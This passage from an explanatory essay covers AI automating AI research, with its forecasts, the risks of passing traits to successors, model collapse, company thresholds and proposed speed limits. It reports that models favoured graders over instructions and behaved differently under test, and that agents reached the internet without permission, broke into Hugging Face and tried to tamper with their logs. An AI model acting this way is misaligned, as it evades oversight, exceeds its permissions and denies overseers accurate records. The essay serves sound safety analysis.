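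Both "naive" forecasts assume that the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress speeding up, which a single doubling cannot show. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that the central finding is significant but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Naam advises giving more weight to data from real work, which would lengthen the forecast timelines.

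Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects from Anthropic's record of Claude-led research that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures gives similar results, with Claude leading about 68 per cent of the research in June 2027 and 93 per cent in December. But agents probably took over the easiest work first. If the three-quarters that Claude does not yet lead includes most of the decisions about what to study and when to abandon an approach, Claude's share will start to grow more slowly well before it reaches 100 per cent.

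## Risks of a self-improvement loop and the rules set for it

If Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research, it will probably produce much of the next Claude's training data, write the training code and help grade the results. A fault in one model could then pass to its successors, as could a fault in the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve it safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

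### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Thompson's lecture described a flaw that someone had planted in a compiler. Language models can pass on traits without anyone planning it, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their best-known experiment went like this:

1. The researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
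2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a "student" on the remaining lists. The student was the same model without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. In another version, the researchers first trained the teacher on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions. Students of normal teachers almost never did.

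The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Two copies of one model start with the same weights, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output pulls its weights towards the teacher's, and the student can pick up other traits as well. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for one small training step. A company therefore has more protection if it pretrains each new model from scratch than if it keeps retraining the same one.

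In these experiments, people created the trait and the teacher was not trying to pass it on, but a more capable model might try to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems with aims of their own could "poison" the development of their successors. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

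### Fifty generations at 99 per cent

A good property can also disappear by accident. Suppose a model reliably admits its mistakes, and each generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping this property. The chance that it survives 50 generations is

0.99^50 = 0.605, or about 61 per cent.

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over many generations:

| Chance of keeping the property each time | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
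|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A check that caught and repaired nine out of ten losses would move a company from the middle row to the bottom one. Fifty generations would take half a century at one generation a year, but a loop that produced a new model every week would complete them in a year.

The calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the others. If every generation uses the same faulty training code, that assumption fails, and the true figure could be much worse. A checker descended from the same line of models may also miss the same faults. RepRap owners avoided this problem by measuring every printer with callipers that no RepRap had made.

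### Training on earlier models' output

Knowledge can disappear in a similar way when models learn from text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

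When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency writes 1,000 new documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and the successor is trained on nothing else, neither it nor any later model trained the same way can learn the fact.

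When Shumailov's team kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In one version of their experiment, each new batch of generated data replaced the old data. In the other, they added it to everything that had come before. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after *n* rounds, compared with the error after one, is

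*n* times as large if new data replaces the old, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times as large if the data accumulates.

After ten rounds, the first error is ten times as large, while the second is only 1.55 times as large. The second never grows beyond about 1.64 times its original size, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and its errors count for less. The team found a similar pattern in small language models and in programs that generate images and molecules.

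This is good news for companies that keep their original data, but it leaves open how to improve on that data. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to write useful examples for models more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, models already avoid this problem by making many attempts and learning from the ones that pass a test, so the quality of the training data depends on the test.

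### Successors that only satisfy the test

EURISKO's H59 and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents both got excellent scores without doing what the scores were supposed to measure. Large models can develop similar behaviour during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model's answers. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over the user's instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

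Diminishing returns make this problem worse. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes to its training method and adopts the 60 that pass, but only 50 of those are real improvements. One in six of the adopted changes then does not improve the method. Once the easy improvements are gone, another 1,000 changes might include only 5 real improvements, while 10 others still pass the test. Two-thirds of the adopted changes would then not improve the method, even though the test is as good as before.

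Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model is careful only when it expects someone to be watching, a good result on a safety test is weak evidence of how it will behave when building its successor.

People can look for such problems themselves, but Chan and colleagues think people may lose both the chance and the skill to do so as they do less of the research. The paper's main example of agents escaping oversight is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

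Although these agents were not designing a successor, their attempt to alter the records shows that a company cannot always rely on logs its agents can reach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. A model that tampered with its successor would probably do so before release too.

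### When progress outruns testing

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could become if AI did all the research and no shortage of chips or data slowed it down. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency. Based on the average of existing estimates from three areas of AI research, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

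During a two-month safety test, the company could then make 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace, so the results would describe a badly outdated model. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* that Pachocki has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

Some defences would speed up as well. Finding and repairing a software flaw is mostly digital work, so AI could help defenders about as much as attackers. In biology, AI could help attackers more. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The paper also warns that a company or government with a large enough lead could escape the checks that courts, rivals and other institutions now provide.

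The paper acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain. Its central estimates of *r*, the return to research effort, run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three research areas extend below the threshold of 1. The paper also raises the same doubts as Forethought about how much past growth in compute, and gains from later training and scaffolds, distort such estimates.

The estimate of the AI workforce is even rougher. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and the paper assumes that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The figure assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's, and the paper acknowledges that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one.

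The paper has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop, and its evidence on compute is mixed. It also says that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it does in other fields, which would give society more time. AI could speed up safety research too. For these reasons, the paper is better read as an argument for preparing than as a forecast.

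### Three companies, three lines

The largest companies have each set a point at which AI's help with AI research calls for special precautions. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of spring 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025:

| Threshold | Definition | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
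| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Two years of progress at the average rate of 2018–2024 in a single year | Much stronger security and a written case that the company has controlled the risk of models pursuing their own aims |
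| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a reviewed safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Judged by speed alone, AI progress would have to become five times as fast to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but only twice as fast to reach Anthropic's. Google DeepMind gives no number. The companies also measure the speedup against different periods, so the same acceleration could reach one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

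At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Google DeepMind relies on its own and Google's safety and compliance councils.

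*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticises both OpenAI's definitions and this arrangement. The post points out that the framework does not say how to recognise a "superhuman" research scientist, even though models already beat people at some narrow research tasks. It adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Both complaints are reasonable, and the lack of outside testing is easier to fix.

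OpenAI judged that neither model in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* reached High for self-improvement. In September, it rated a model Critical for the first time, though for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that this model, GPT-6 Astra, could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching Critical delayed the model but did not stop it permanently. OpenAI had paused some work on it, and then planned a release with stronger safeguards.

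Companies can also change their rules as they approach the limits they set. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some revision makes sense, since parts of the document date from 2023. OpenAI has also been developing a different kind of requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any company continues a large reinforcement-learning run, though OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case.

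### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument, using some unpublished Anthropic material. Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before replacing the researchers.

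METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The tests are the better reason, since a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. METR also recommended indicators that would give an earlier warning, and then reviewed changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

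METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking a possibility, and by autumn that possibility was the main issue, because METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Part of this dispute is about whether the threshold should apply to total progress or only to AI's contribution. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's overall pace had doubled by October, but AI's contribution was a speedup of only about 1.7 times. Anthropic would therefore be at or near the threshold on the first measure but not on the second. METR's plausible range for the total also extends both above and below the threshold. With measurements this uncertain, a cautious company would take the extra precautions before it was sure it had crossed the threshold.

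### A speed limit between generations

Several people who run AI companies now want rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The essay follows one from September that called for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains. It outlines laws that would require companies to:

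- assess the risks before they train or deploy powerful models, including inside the company;
- submit models to government or approved testers, who could block unsafe ones;
- give independent evaluators access like that of employees;
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one;
- meet stricter safety standards as their models become more capable.

In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the research became, and a 60-day wait about six. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own,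 which would allow about 26. That may still leave time for some tests, but it would limit a fast loop only very loosely.

Even the longer wait has weaknesses. It limits the number of steps but not their size, so a company could make a much larger improvement in each generation. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait. And a company might keep improving one model through later training without calling it a new model. The law would need to define how much improvement starts a new waiting period, which requires an accepted measure of capability.

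In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first, they would have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier.

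OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced, so for now Amodei's waiting period is easier to turn into law.

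### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Evaluators working inside a company could check whether the company was following such rules. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, will have six staff there for four months. They will look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and examine whether someone reading the models' reasoning could detect this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

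The other two are METR and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Assessors can see unfinished models, source code and training data, but only as much as they and OpenAI agree is necessary for each evaluation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. An assessor with limited access may not know which records to ask for. Apollo Research does have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. This will help readers judge how much to trust a clean result, though it won't reveal what is missing.

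Disclosure rules would reach companies that do not invite anyone in. OpenAI has called for laws requiring AI companies to publish their progress towards RSI. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting laws either fail to cover AI research inside companies properly or do not specify what to report. They suggest collecting:

- the share of research contributions that come from AI;
- how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient;
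- how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
- how the company decides to give AI systems more work, and how it supervises them;
- incidents involving AI systems inside the company.

Publishing everything could help competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting to governments and outside auditors, which would avoid much of that problem and still let someone check the numbers.

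### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, proposed a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want companies to train AI to do research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, instead of trying to remove people from the loop. They think this would be safer and quicker to achieve, and would also make the people more capable.

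Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Agents working alone were good at engineering but poor at deciding which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic's staff said AI helped mainly as an assistant. A human partner can supply the missing judgement and notice when a result makes no sense.

The partnership between people and AI agents may not last as the agents improve. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each propose ten changes a day, and a person needs five minutes to review each change. The company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. If it employed ten, they would have to approve most changes without reading them. To keep the partnership workable, the company would have to reserve human attention for the most important decisions, such as what to reward in training and when to give a new model more access.

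### The case against slowing down

A company that keeps people in the loop, or waits 90 days, may fall behind one that does neither. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. An enforceable rule for all companies would reduce this competitive pressure.

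Such a rule would also have to cover smaller companies. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists four start-ups in the field: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Some of their work might not involve training the most capable models. Chan and colleagues suggest basing the strictest reporting and auditing duties on a system's ability to do AI research, which could cover a small company with a very good automated researcher.

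Competition between countries is harder to deal with. President Trump has argued that strict rules could help China catch up. Amodei proposes blocking China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, so that American companies have time to be careful. This could preserve the American lead for a while, but it gives China little reason to join an agreement to slow down. Chan and colleagues favour international agreements and research into how to verify them.

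Amodei has been criticised from both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the opposite complaint, that they would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except its favourite.

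Delay may also lead to deaths, because faster progress could bring medical treatments forward by years or even decades. A 90-day wait before each of four generations would delay the fourth model by almost a year. But the proposed wait applies only to using a model to build its successor. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and start using each new one as soon as it passed its safety tests.
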